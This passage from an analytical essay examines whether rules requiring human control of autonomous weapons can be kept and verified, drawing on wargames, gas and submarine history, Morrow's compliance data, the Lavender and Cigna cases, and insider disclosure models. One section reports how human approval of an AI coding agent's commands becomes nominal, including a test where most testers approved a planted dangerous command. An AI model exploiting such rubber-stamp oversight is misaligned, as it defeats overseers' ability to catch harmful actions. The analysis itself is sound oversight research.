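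The game's rules explain much of this. Wallace and Mills (2021), two US Army officials, point out in *Bringing Robotic Warfare Into Combat Formations* that the remote vehicles worked only within sight of a control vehicle and without jamming, and that each control vehicle could handle just two. The autonomous vehicles always did what the players wanted. The game compared a badly connected remote weapon with a flawless autonomous one, and included no vehicle that could drive itself but needed human approval to fire. It therefore shows the value of perfect autonomy rather than what an army could expect from a real system.

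In another RAND game, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

This was an exploratory game, so it can show how such escalation might happen but not how often. The concern persists in later work. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes fears of "flash wars", in which automated forces respond to each other before leaders can intervene. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists speed and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily) among the risks, but predicts that this bias will decline with experience and that stability will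 depend mainly on whether nuclear forces can survive a first strike.

Escalation lowers g only if the owner expects to suffer from it. A state that automates a border battery may win more skirmishes but also raise the risk of a war that neither side wants. If its officers count only the skirmishes and treat the risk of war as the politicians' responsibility, they will overestimate what they gain by removing the operator.

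### Where the person costs most

The value of full autonomy varies enough between tasks that a single figure for g would mislead.

| Task | Cost of a human decision | What jamming changes |
|---|---|---|
| Striking a depot or bridge | Almost none, since a person can choose it before launch | Little, if the drone can navigate alone |
| Attacking a vehicle that an operator can see | Usually a few seconds | Little after lock-on, but an earlier loss of the link ends the attack |
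| Searching for moving targets far behind the front | Small while a link lasts | Human approval may become impossible |
| Shooting down a fast missile | Seconds that may decide the outcome | Little for a crew beside the launcher, much for a distant headquarters |
| Stopping a massed drone attack | A queue of decisions | Depends on whether operators have cables to the guns |

A rule that accepted a human veto for missile defence would remove most of the temptation to break it there, because the crew is usually close enough to keep a wired connection. Weapons that search a jammed area are harder to accommodate, because a human can neither approve nor veto an attack without a link. A state must then give up some targets, pay for better communications or break the rule.

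Matched trials could measure that sacrifice. An army would send the same drones, with the same sensors and software, against the same mixture of enemy vehicles, decoys, civilian cars and friendly forces. It would randomly choose which drones had to wait for human approval, and repeat the trial at several levels of jamming. Observers would count valid targets hit, wrong targets attacked, drones lost and staff needed. The defenders would need to be free to invent new tricks, or the trial would miss the effect of deception.

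If human approval lowered the hit rate from 90 to 70 per cent, about 60 flights with approval and 60 without would usually be enough to detect the drop. Detecting a drop from 75 to 70 per cent would take about 1,250 of each. Rare mistakes are much harder to measure. An army that saw no friendly fire in 300 flights could be confident only that the rate was below about 1 per cent. To show that a system was safer than Patriot was in 2003, it would need around 60,000 flights without a mistake. Armies can therefore measure how much removing human approval improves the hit rate long before they can measure how many more rare mistakes it causes.

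## Whether bans on use hold when possession cannot be checked

States have sometimes kept a weapon for years without using it, under rules that gave nobody the right to inspect their stocks. Under such a rule, called a use ban, each party may own the weapon, watches whether its enemy uses it, and responds in kind if it does. A possession ban also forbids owning the weapon, so someone has to look for hidden stocks. If human control took the form of a use ban, both sides could keep an autonomous mode in their software and promise only not to attack with it, so neither would need to read the other's code.

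In wartime, the threat of retaliation in kind can outweigh a very large temptation to break a ban. Half of the wars examined in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) ended within 237 days, which corresponds to a chance of about 2 per cent per week that a war ends. A government that considers only what happens before the war ends would then have a weekly discount factor, δ, of about 0.98. If its enemy always recognises a breach and retaliates from the following week, the condition δ ≥ g/(1 + g) holds for any temptation, g, up to almost 50 times the weekly value of mutual restraint. The threat fails if the enemy cannot recognise the breach, has no means to retaliate, or would lose the war before it could do so.

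### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol, the best-known ban on use, came about partly because a stricter rule failed. At a League of Nations conference in Geneva in 1925, the United States proposed banning exports of poison gas. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) recounts how countries without a chemical industry objected that they would be at the mercy of those that had one. The delegates also had trouble distinguishing war gases from industrial chemicals. The League's military advisers had already concluded in 1920 that limits on peacetime production would not prevent use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question.

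The Geneva Protocol forbids the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but lets states develop, produce and stockpile them. It has no verification mechanism, according to NTI, an American non-profit. The parties made their promise only to one another, so the Protocol did not protect colonies, insurgents or states that had not joined. Many parties also declared on joining that they would stop observing it towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it first, so in effect they agreed not to use gas first.

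Britain and Germany both held large stocks of gas during the Second World War, but neither used it against the other. The United States shipped mustard-gas bombs to Italy in 1943 so that it could retaliate if Germany used gas first. A German air raid destroyed the ship in Bari harbour. The gas killed dozens of people, and doctors recognised it from the victims' burns. A taboo may also have restrained both sides, but armies that kept gas close to the front for retaliation clearly expected the threat to help deter a gas attack.

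Several states used gas on enemies that could not retaliate in kind. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan used it extensively in China from 1937, and Morrow notes that China had no chemical weapons to match. Iraq began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983. United Nations investigators confirmed this the following year, but Iraq continued until 1988, so exposure without retaliation did not stop it. This pattern fits deterrence by retaliation but does not prove it, because the victims were also short of gas masks, which made gas more useful against them than it would have been against British or German troops.

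### Submarines and blinding lasers

The rules on submarine warfare collapsed in both world wars, even though a torpedoed merchant ship is at least as easy to notice as a gas attack. The rules required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew on board before sinking a merchant ship. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that this left the submarine vulnerable to even lightly armed merchant ships. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War and then gave up.

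In the Second World War, the United States began unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The United States depended on merchant ships to supply its forces across the Pacific, so Japan could have hurt it badly by doing the same. But Japan did not use its submarines against Allied merchant shipping, and the United States gained a huge advantage.

The submarine rules required captains to give up concealment, which was most of a submarine's value. Requiring every drone to wait for an operator's approval would cause a similar loss where jamming cuts the radio link, so an army there might break the rule even if it knew the enemy would notice.

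In 1995, states agreed to ban the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, and the ban has held. It covers lasers by purpose, not power, so armies can keep lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, list this ban among several that states regularly respect without any compliance measures, along with those on expanding bullets and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect. But armies have many other ways to disable an enemy soldier, so they lose little by obeying these bans.

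### Compliance across a century of wars

Morrow's data allow a broader comparison. He and a team of assistants rated how each side treated each of its enemies in interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. The ratings cover nine subjects and reflect how serious and frequent the violations were. The table gives results for five of the subjects.

| Subject | Pairs of enemies | At least one side broke the rules | Both sides broke them |
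|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23% | 9% |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 76% | 32% |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 93% | 73% |
| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 98% | 88% |

The figures for gas overstate compliance because Morrow counted a state as compliant if specialist histories reported no use, and he included states that had no gas but could have made some. Even so, the gap between gas and the other subjects is very wide.

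Morrow explains the ranking by how easily individuals can break a rule on their own. Soldiers can use gas only if their commanders issue it, whereas anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. The other side may mistake such a killing for official policy and retaliate, and the rule can then break down even though neither government wanted it to. Rules on human control could be closer to those on prisoners than to those on gas. If the autonomous mode is a setting on an ordinary drone, a crew under fire can switch it on without permission. Governments could reduce this danger by locking the setting so that only a senior headquarters can unlock it.

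The data also suggest that states respond to each other. On a four-level scale from full compliance to none, the two sides were no more than one level apart in 93 per cent of cases. After one side's first violation, the other committed one within five days about five times in six. The two sides' compliance matched more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Some of this similarity could arise because bitter wars make everybody behave worse. Morrow used statistical methods to separate that effect from states' responses to each other, but his ratings describe whole wars and cannot show what caused each response. They also cannot show how often fear of a response prevented the first violation, since a deterred state looks the same as one that never wanted to break the rule.

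Morrow also identified 17 cases in which a state committed serious violations much earlier than his model predicted. In 11 of them, including Japan's use of gas in China, he judged that breaking the rule would favour the state even if its enemy retaliated.

Lamberth and Scharre reach similar conclusions from a survey that runs from papal bans on the crossbow to modern nuclear treaties. They find that states give up weapons more readily when the weapons are horrible and not very useful, and that fear of retaliation matters more than whether an agreement is legally binding. In wartime, complete bans have generally held better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Britain and Germany, for example, at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. That restraint ended after August 1940, when German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, and Britain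 bombed Berlin in return.

This is a reading of selected cases rather than a statistical test, and a weapon can easily be judged useless just because states gave it up. Still, the finding about complete bans is discouraging for human-control rules because they are partial bans, which permit a drone when a person approves the attack and forbid the same drone when nobody does.

### Whether states promise only what is easy

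States may have a good record of compliance only because they made promises that were easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes. This does not show that rehearsals are unnecessary, because the orchestra may have switched to easier music. The paper argues that states likewise avoid negotiating treaties they expect to break. A high rate of compliance without enforcement is therefore weak evidence that states would keep a demanding treaty that was not enforced.

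A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In one model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefit of the treaty.

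Arms control gives some support to the argument made by Downs and colleagues. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed the number of nuclear weapons on each side to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 demanded much more, and there was far more cheating. One Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced, and Downs and colleagues cite a historian who argues that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. That weakens the case that navies could easily watch each other without inspectors. The missile and troop reductions that began in 1987 were deep and had no formal provisions for punishing violations, but Downs and colleagues doubt how much can be learned from them, since the Soviet system was coming to an end.

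The objection is very strong for blinding lasers and weaker for gas. Italy, Japan and Iraq all found gas worth using when their enemies could not retaliate in kind, so some states did give up something by not using it. For human control, the objection means that a record of compliance with one weapon may not predict compliance with another. An army can easily promise that a person will choose which bridge to bomb. If it keeps that promise for ten years, its rivals still learn little about whether it would leave drones idle in a jammed area.

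### Recognising an autonomous strike

Gas leaves burns and residues that doctors and chemists can identify, whereas an autonomous strike can leave the same crater as a piloted one. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* draws the same contrast with blinding lasers and landmines, whose use is fairly easy to prove afterwards. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and states that use it to kill will probably hide the fact.

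A United Nations report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the drone in this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could carry the technology. The words "remotely engaged" would fit a piloted attack just as well as an autonomous one. If a rule on human control had been in force, the victims would not have known whether Turkey's client had broken it. If the rule had been a contract between states, like the Geneva Protocol, it might not have covered an armed group.

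Kallenborn thinks investigators could still learn a good deal during and after an attack. Like Altmann, he would look for reactions too fast for a person and swarms too large for people to steer. But he adds that drones following pre-programmed satellite-navigation routes can look coordinated without choosing any targets.

Investigators can learn more from wreckage. A drone with no means of receiving commands probably flew by itself, but this does not prove a breach, since a person may have chosen the target before launch. A drone with no chip suited to AI probably did not choose its own target, which could help to clear a falsely accused state. The presence of such a chip proves little, because software may only have guided the drone to a target that a person picked. Investigators would therefore also want to find software that searches for targets, as Ukrainian investigators reportedly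 did in the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia. This can be hard because military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and investigators have no reference copies of their software to compare.

Some invented numbers show how much the quality of this evidence matters. Suppose A starts out 99 per cent sure that B is keeping the rule:

- A very fast reaction occurs in 60 per cent of autonomous attacks and 10 per cent of piloted ones. Seeing one raises A's estimate of a breach from 1 to about 6 per cent.
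- A wreck with target-searching software and no receiver turns up after 30 per cent of autonomous attacks and 0.1 per cent of piloted ones. Finding one raises the estimate to about 75 per cent.

Such wrecks could be much rarer and still be useful, because modern armies lose so many drones. Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million. If only one autonomous strike in 1,000 left convincing wreckage, the chance of finding at least one such wreck would be 39 per cent after 500 strikes and 95 per cent after 3,000. With g = 0.5 and the weekly discount factor of 0.98, a weekly discovery chance of about 1 per cent would deter a breach, provided there were no false alarms. Forensic work could therefore discourage an army from using autonomy routinely in a long war, but it would do little to deter an army that saved its autonomous mode for a surprise attack on the first day.

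### Making the attacker prove human control

Gubrud and Altmann would put the burden of proof on the attacking state. Under their scheme of sealed recordings, a state under suspicion would have to produce a record of a person selecting the target and ordering the strike. The operator and commander would each hold a physical key that identifies them, and the weapon would not work without the keys. If the state could not produce a matching record, the victim would not have to prove from wreckage that a machine had made the decision.

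Between states that cooperate, Gubrud and Altmann's 2013 proposal comes closest to making an autonomous strike as recognisable as a gas attack. It also gives an honest state a way to refute a false accusation. Every remotely operated weapon would be on a register and carry its own recorder for inspectors to check. But in 2013 most armed drones were aircraft that returned to base. An army that uses up a million cheap drones would find this very expensive, and a drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its recorder too. The record at the control station would survive, but an enemy might struggle to match it to a particular drone, or even to establish whose drone it was.

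The scheme is also slow. Altmann expected inspectors to see recordings only after months, but in Morrow's data most replies to a first violation came within five days. In a war, the victim would probably have retaliated long before the inquiry began. An innocent state could try to prevent this by releasing its recording at once, but that would show the enemy what its sensors can detect. The scheme looks more useful for occasional drone strikes outside a major war, when the accuser can wait.

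### When the answer cannot be taken back

An army that answers a gas attack with gas can stop the next day, and its enemy will notice. But if it answers an autonomous attack by dropping human approval, the enemy cannot see whether it later restores it. Restoring approval may also be hard, because by then the army may have moved its drone operators to other units, stopped buying jam-resistant radios and built its tactics around faster weapons. Its response would come close to grim trigger, a strategy in which retaliation is permanent.

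A government needs much stronger evidence before it takes a step it cannot reverse. Suppose that g = 0.5, δ = 0.9 per year, and A suspects B of a breach that will continue until A responds.

- **If both can return to the rule after A's answer,** ignoring a real breach leaves A with −10 in total, compared with 9 if it answers. Answering an imaginary breach costs A only 0.4, because it gains for a year, spends the next in mutual breach and then returns to normal. A does better to answer if it thinks a breach is at least 2 per cent likely.
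- **If neither can return,** ignoring a real breach still leaves A with −10, but answering it brings only 0. Answering an imaginary breach reduces A's total from 10 to 1.5. A should now wait until it thinks a breach is at least 46 per cent likely.

The fast reaction in the earlier example raised A's suspicion to 6 per cent, which would justify a reversible response but not a permanent one. The wreck would justify either. B can make the same calculation, so if A's response would be permanent, B has little to fear from a breach that leaves only weak evidence.

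Kallenborn suggests economic or diplomatic sanctions, which governments can lift. Responses that differ in kind from the violation have less precedent than one might expect. Morrow looked for signs that states answered one kind of violation with another, for instance by mistreating prisoners after an air raid on civilians, and found no regular pattern. His test was weak and covered only conduct in war, so it does not rule out sanctions by countries that are not fighting.

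An army could also make retaliation in kind easier to reverse by allowing autonomous attacks by only one type of drone, in one area, for a fixed number of weeks, while keeping its operators in training and its radios in service. Gubrud and Altmann's records might be especially valuable at the end of that period. If both sides resumed recording their attacks, each would have some evidence that the other had returned to human control, which it could not get by looking at the drones.

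With nuclear weapons, a response after a rival broke the ban would come too late, so a government that suspected its rival of automating its launch system might automate its own in advance. Doing so would not force the rival to return to human control, and it would add a second system that might launch by mistake.

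## Whether human approval is real or nominal

Under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, a state accused of an autonomous strike could clear itself with a recording of a person ordering it. The recording would prove that someone gave the order, but not that they had a real chance to decide otherwise. Approval is nominal when a person formally authorises each decision but lacks the time, information or freedom to judge it. A party that allows this formally complies with a human-control rule and still gets much of the speed of a machine acting alone.

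### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose an officer has to approve or reject 600 proposed strikes in a ten-hour shift. That leaves one minute for each, without breaks. If checking the evidence properly takes five minutes, the officer can check at most 120 proposals, and at least 480 get no proper check. An army can reach this point just by buying software that proposes more targets and keeping the same number of staff.

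Software can quickly increase the amount of work each person answers for. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in an army corps using the American Maven Smart System matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. Each of the 20 therefore answered for about 100 times as much work. This does not show that they approved targets carelessly, since the software may have taken over gathering and sorting data.

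An officer who sees only what the machine displays cannot check it, even with more time. If the software has confused two men with the same name, the officer needs the phone records or photographs behind its score to find the mistake. In nuclear command, a president with six minutes and a single AI-written assessment would still make the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but would have nothing to check the assessment against.

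An officer may also have the time and evidence to judge a target but be afraid to reject it. His superiors may hear about it if he rejects a real target, while often nobody investigates if he approves an innocent one. An officer who cares about his career will then approve targets even when he has doubts.

Finally, a commander can approve a class of targets in advance, so that each later approval only confirms that a target belongs to the class. Advance approval can involve real judgement, as when a captain lets the ship's guns fire at any incoming missile for the next ten minutes and knows what he is authorising. The approval becomes nominal when the class is so broad, or the commander understands the software that defines it so poorly, that he cannot foresee what he has approved.

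A rival would have great difficulty seeing whether human approval is real or nominal. The weapon, its software and its radio link are the same in both cases, and the records show a person approving every time. The differences are in the number of staff, what the screen shows and what happens to people who refuse.

The party may not admit the change to itself either. Officers usually relax their checks because the machine has done well so far, and each step seems reasonable at the time. There may never be a point when anyone decides to break the promise. The government can then sincerely assure its rival that it complies, and even a spy who read the minister's private papers would find no evidence of a breach.

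### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation of nominal approval concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the general use of the list, and officers no longer had to look at the intelligence behind each name.

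The widely quoted figure of 20 seconds per target comes from a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. He used the time to confirm that the target was a man, did this dozens of times a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate check of expected civilian deaths remained, but the officers said the army had set the permitted number in advance for all junior targets, at times as high as 15 or 20.

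One person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or in nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. But the lack of information mattered more than the lack of time. B.'s check, which relied on the target's voice, could catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake. Even an hour of listening would not have revealed that a man was a policeman, a militant's relative or someone who had been given a militant's phone. B. said that phones passed to someone else caused most of the mistakes.

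B. also said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. Lowering the threshold normally leads to more mistakes, so the 90 per cent accuracy that had justified the general approval may no longer have applied.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It says an analyst must identify every target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Its procedures require a separate assessment for each strike and forbid strikes by category.

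The army and the officers could both be telling the truth, because the army is describing its rules and the officers are describing what they did in the first weeks of the war. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also finds the two accounts partly compatible and says the dispute is over what analysts did after the software's initial analysis. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, notes that targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders, so practice may also have varied.

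The evidence for the 20-second figure is thin. Meyer (2024) notes in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that the sources are anonymous and that Fortune could not verify their claims. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the army's use of Lavender to the confidence level its commanders accepted. Even if they are right, much of the decision was made for a whole class of targets rather than for each target. A commander who accepts an error rate for a whole list has approved the list in advance, and later approvals add little unless analysts can, and do, depart from the list.

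+972 Magazine, which published the investigation, later interviewed experts who insisted that people had chosen how to use the software and remained responsible for the results. A government could use the same point to argue that it had never given up human control. A rule requiring only that humans decide would not settle the matter, because it would leave open whether a human must judge each target or may judge thousands at once.

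### Signing denials in batches

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on company documents and anonymous interviews, that the insurer Cigna used software to compare each treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna would pay. The software sent mismatches to the company's doctors, who, according to former employees, signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

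Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Every month, doctors received a scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to pay routine claims faster, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The Hospitalist reports that customers have since sued the company over the system. The documents show how little time the doctors spent, but not how many denials were wrong. Successful appeals would not reveal that number either, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

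The system also changed which claims were worth denying. A proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the treatments, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay. When it considered adding one nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. In Gaza, according to Abraham's sources, the army changed its policy before it came to rely on software. In earlier wars it had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, to keep civilian deaths in proportion to the military gain. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, it decided to target militants of every rank this way, and it relied on software because staff could not investigate tens of thousands of people one by one. Nominal approval can let an organization make decisions that would be too expensive or too numerous for people to judge individually.

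### Programmers and their coding agents

AI coding agents ask for permission so often that companies can measure approval on a large scale. Users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of its requests to take an action such as running a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, they reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for whole tasks, so they are evidently willing to say no when they want to think about the question.

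By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, so that they run without a request for approval. Some of these rules name a single program, such as Python. Because a Python script can do almost anything, a rule that allows Python in effect permits nearly every command.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

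The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still miss most of them. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated checker the default, and it did not say how many harmless commands the checker would have blocked in the same test.

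A company that had promised human approval of every action would break its promise by switching to an automated checker, but the switch might improve safety. Where human approval is already nominal, keeping it does more to protect the company's reputation than to protect people from the machine.

### What people do with wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied automation bias, or excessive reliance on a machine, among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

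Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. This figure combines good and bad advice from both sources, so it is not an error rate. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most.

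In 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 18.2 per cent for the public.

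The cadets probably overruled the machine less often than the apparent rate of about 92 per cent, and the public less often than about 82 per cent, because anyone who had already made the same mistake as the machine would also have kept their answer. The paper says that it counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in 44 per cent of them, would produce about 519 rounds, and the analysis includes 516, which suggests that almost none were excluded.

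If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77 per cent for the cadets and 52 per cent for the public), cadets who were right at first would have overruled the wrong advice about 89 per cent of the time, and members of the public about 65 per cent. Some of the public's switching may have been sensible, since people who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice.

Either way, participants in the aircraft experiment resisted bad advice far more often than the coding testers did. The tasks differed in many ways, but two differences probably matter for weapons. The aircraft participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer who approves targets from a list sees the machine's answer first. The advice they received was also wrong about half the time, while the coding testers met one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Kahn and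 colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these mistakes when a machine is consistently accurate, so improving the software may weaken human supervision.

People can also be wrong to overrule the machine. In 1988, the combat system of the American warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

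### Why the approval rate proves little

Suppose the software is right about 97 per cent of the 600 strikes it proposes in a shift, so that 582 are right and 18 are wrong. Three officers could produce these results:

| Officer | Proposals approved | Wrong proposals stopped | Right proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges perfectly | 97% | 18 of 18 | 0 of 582 |
| Rejects 18 at random | 97% | About 0.5 of 18 | About 17.5 of 582 |
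| Approves everything | 100% | 0 of 18 | 0 of 582 |

The first two officers have the same approval rate, although one judges perfectly and the other does not judge at all. A government could order its staff to reject 3 per cent of targets to make its records look convincing. Likewise, most of the requests to Claude Code were probably harmless, so the 97 per cent approval rate does not show that its users are careless, although the test with planted commands suggests that they are.

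A more useful statistic is the share of wrong proposals a person stops minus the share of right proposals they stop. It is 100 per cent for the officer who judges perfectly and zero for the other two. Subtracting the second share prevents an officer from scoring well by rejecting everything.

Calculating it requires knowing which proposals were wrong, and an army often never finds out. The army can get round this by planting proposals it knows to be wrong (seeded errors) among the real ones. Airports already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see.

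### Whether a rule can demand real judgement

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green thinks the rules can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person who checks the output. If something goes wrong, that person may also be blamed for a system that others chose. Green wants agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then give the public a say.

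If Green is right, a human-control rule could be worse than no rule. A public that would have opposed an autonomous weapon might accept the same weapon with an officer who has 20 seconds to approve each attack.

But the demand for evidence also suggests writing the rule so that somebody can test whether the approval is real. The rule could set a minimum time for each decision, limit how many decisions one person may make in a shift, and require a minimum score for catching deliberately planted errors. At five minutes per decision, the officer in the opening example could make no more than 120 decisions, so the army would need five officers for the 600.

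| Requirement | What it would expose | How approval could still be nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time | Approvals within seconds | The officer waits without reading anything |
| Limit on decisions per shift | Too few staff | The officer sees only the machine's score |
| Seeded errors | An officer who cannot or does not judge | The planted errors are easier to spot than real ones |

Seeded errors directly test whether officers stop errors, so they would also reveal failures caused by missing information or a fear of refusing, provided that the officers do not know which cases are tests. Adding 20 to a shift of 600 decisions would create little extra work. An officer who catches 80 per cent would stop 16 on average, and one who does no better than Anthropic's testers would stop fewer than three. But it would take about 200 seeded errors per officer to reliably distinguish one who catches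 90 per cent from one who catches 80.

Planted false targets have to resemble the software's real mistakes, such as missing that a phone has changed hands, and the system has to remove them before an approval reaches a weapon. Neither a minimum review time nor a planted false target is practical when a missile arrives within a minute, so a rule for air defence would have to rely on advance approval, tested in exercises.

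All this would help a government that wants to know whether its own officers are exercising judgement, but convincing a rival is harder. The sealed recordings that Altmann proposed could help inspectors check officers' time and workload. By opening the records of a random shift, inspectors could count the approvals and see what was on the officer's screen. A state could also seal the list of planted errors before the shift began, so that it couldn't choose afterwards which cases had been tests. But it could still secretly tell its officers what to look for, and outsiders would probably learn of this only if an officer spoke up.

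## Whether insiders reveal hidden breaches

Satellite images can't show whether a drone waits for its operator, but the engineers who removed the waiting step know, as do the people who tested the change and the officers who ordered it. Insiders have provided much of what outsiders know about nominal approval. Six intelligence officers described Lavender, and former employees described how Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches. If enough insiders are likely to talk, a party can't count on a breach staying hidden.

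### How many people share the secret

Suppose that n people know about a breach and that each discloses it with probability q in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disclosure is then

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 1 per cent, the chance that at least one insider reveals the breach in a given year is about 39 per cent with 50 insiders and about 5 per cent with five. In the repeated game with g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, deterring a breach requires a detection chance of at least 5.6 per cent per year, so six insiders are enough but five are not.

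A disclosure deters only if the rival hears of it and believes it. If half of all disclosures reach the rival, and it believes half of those, the chance of detection with 50 insiders falls from 39 per cent to 10, and passing the threshold takes about 25 insiders instead of six.

Insiders also influence one another. Suppose that in half of all programmes people are so loyal or so frightened that nobody ever talks, while in the other half q is 2 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, and with 50 insiders the chance of a disclosure in the first year falls only from 39 to 32 per cent. But the chance that the secret survives for ten years rises from under 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, because in half of the programmes nobody ever talks.

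Extra witnesses can make disclosure less likely. Suppose each insider gains 2 if the breach is exposed but loses 1 by speaking up. Each would prefer that someone else speak up, a situation game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. If all insiders follow the same strategy, the chance that at least one speaks up is 75 per cent with two insiders but only about 51 per cent with 50.

### How long two weapons secrets lasted

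Israel began building its nuclear reactor near Dimona in 1958. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there, gave details of the weapons programme to the British press in 1986, 28 years later. Foreign governments had long suspected the programme, so he mainly added public evidence. The Israeli intelligence agency Mossad lured him to Italy, drugged him and abducted him. After a secret trial, a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent nearly 12 of them in solitary confinement. Israel had never joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, so Vanunu did not expose a breach of it. However, somebody who did expose a breach might expect similar treatment, even from a democracy.

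The Soviet biological weapons programme did break a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. A year earlier, the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian network that employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior biologists, defected to Britain and described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Its true size had stayed secret for about 14 years under the treaty. No second witness of that rank appeared until 1992, when Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, defected. He confirmed Pasechnik's account.

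A q of 1 per cent looks far too high for such a state. Many of Biopreparat's staff presumably did not know what their work was for. If 1,000 did know, one disclosure in 15 years corresponds to about 0.007 per cent per person per year. At that rate, the chance that any of 50 insiders would disclose a breach in a given year is only 0.3 per cent. This is a rough guess from one case, in a country that made it very hard to leave.

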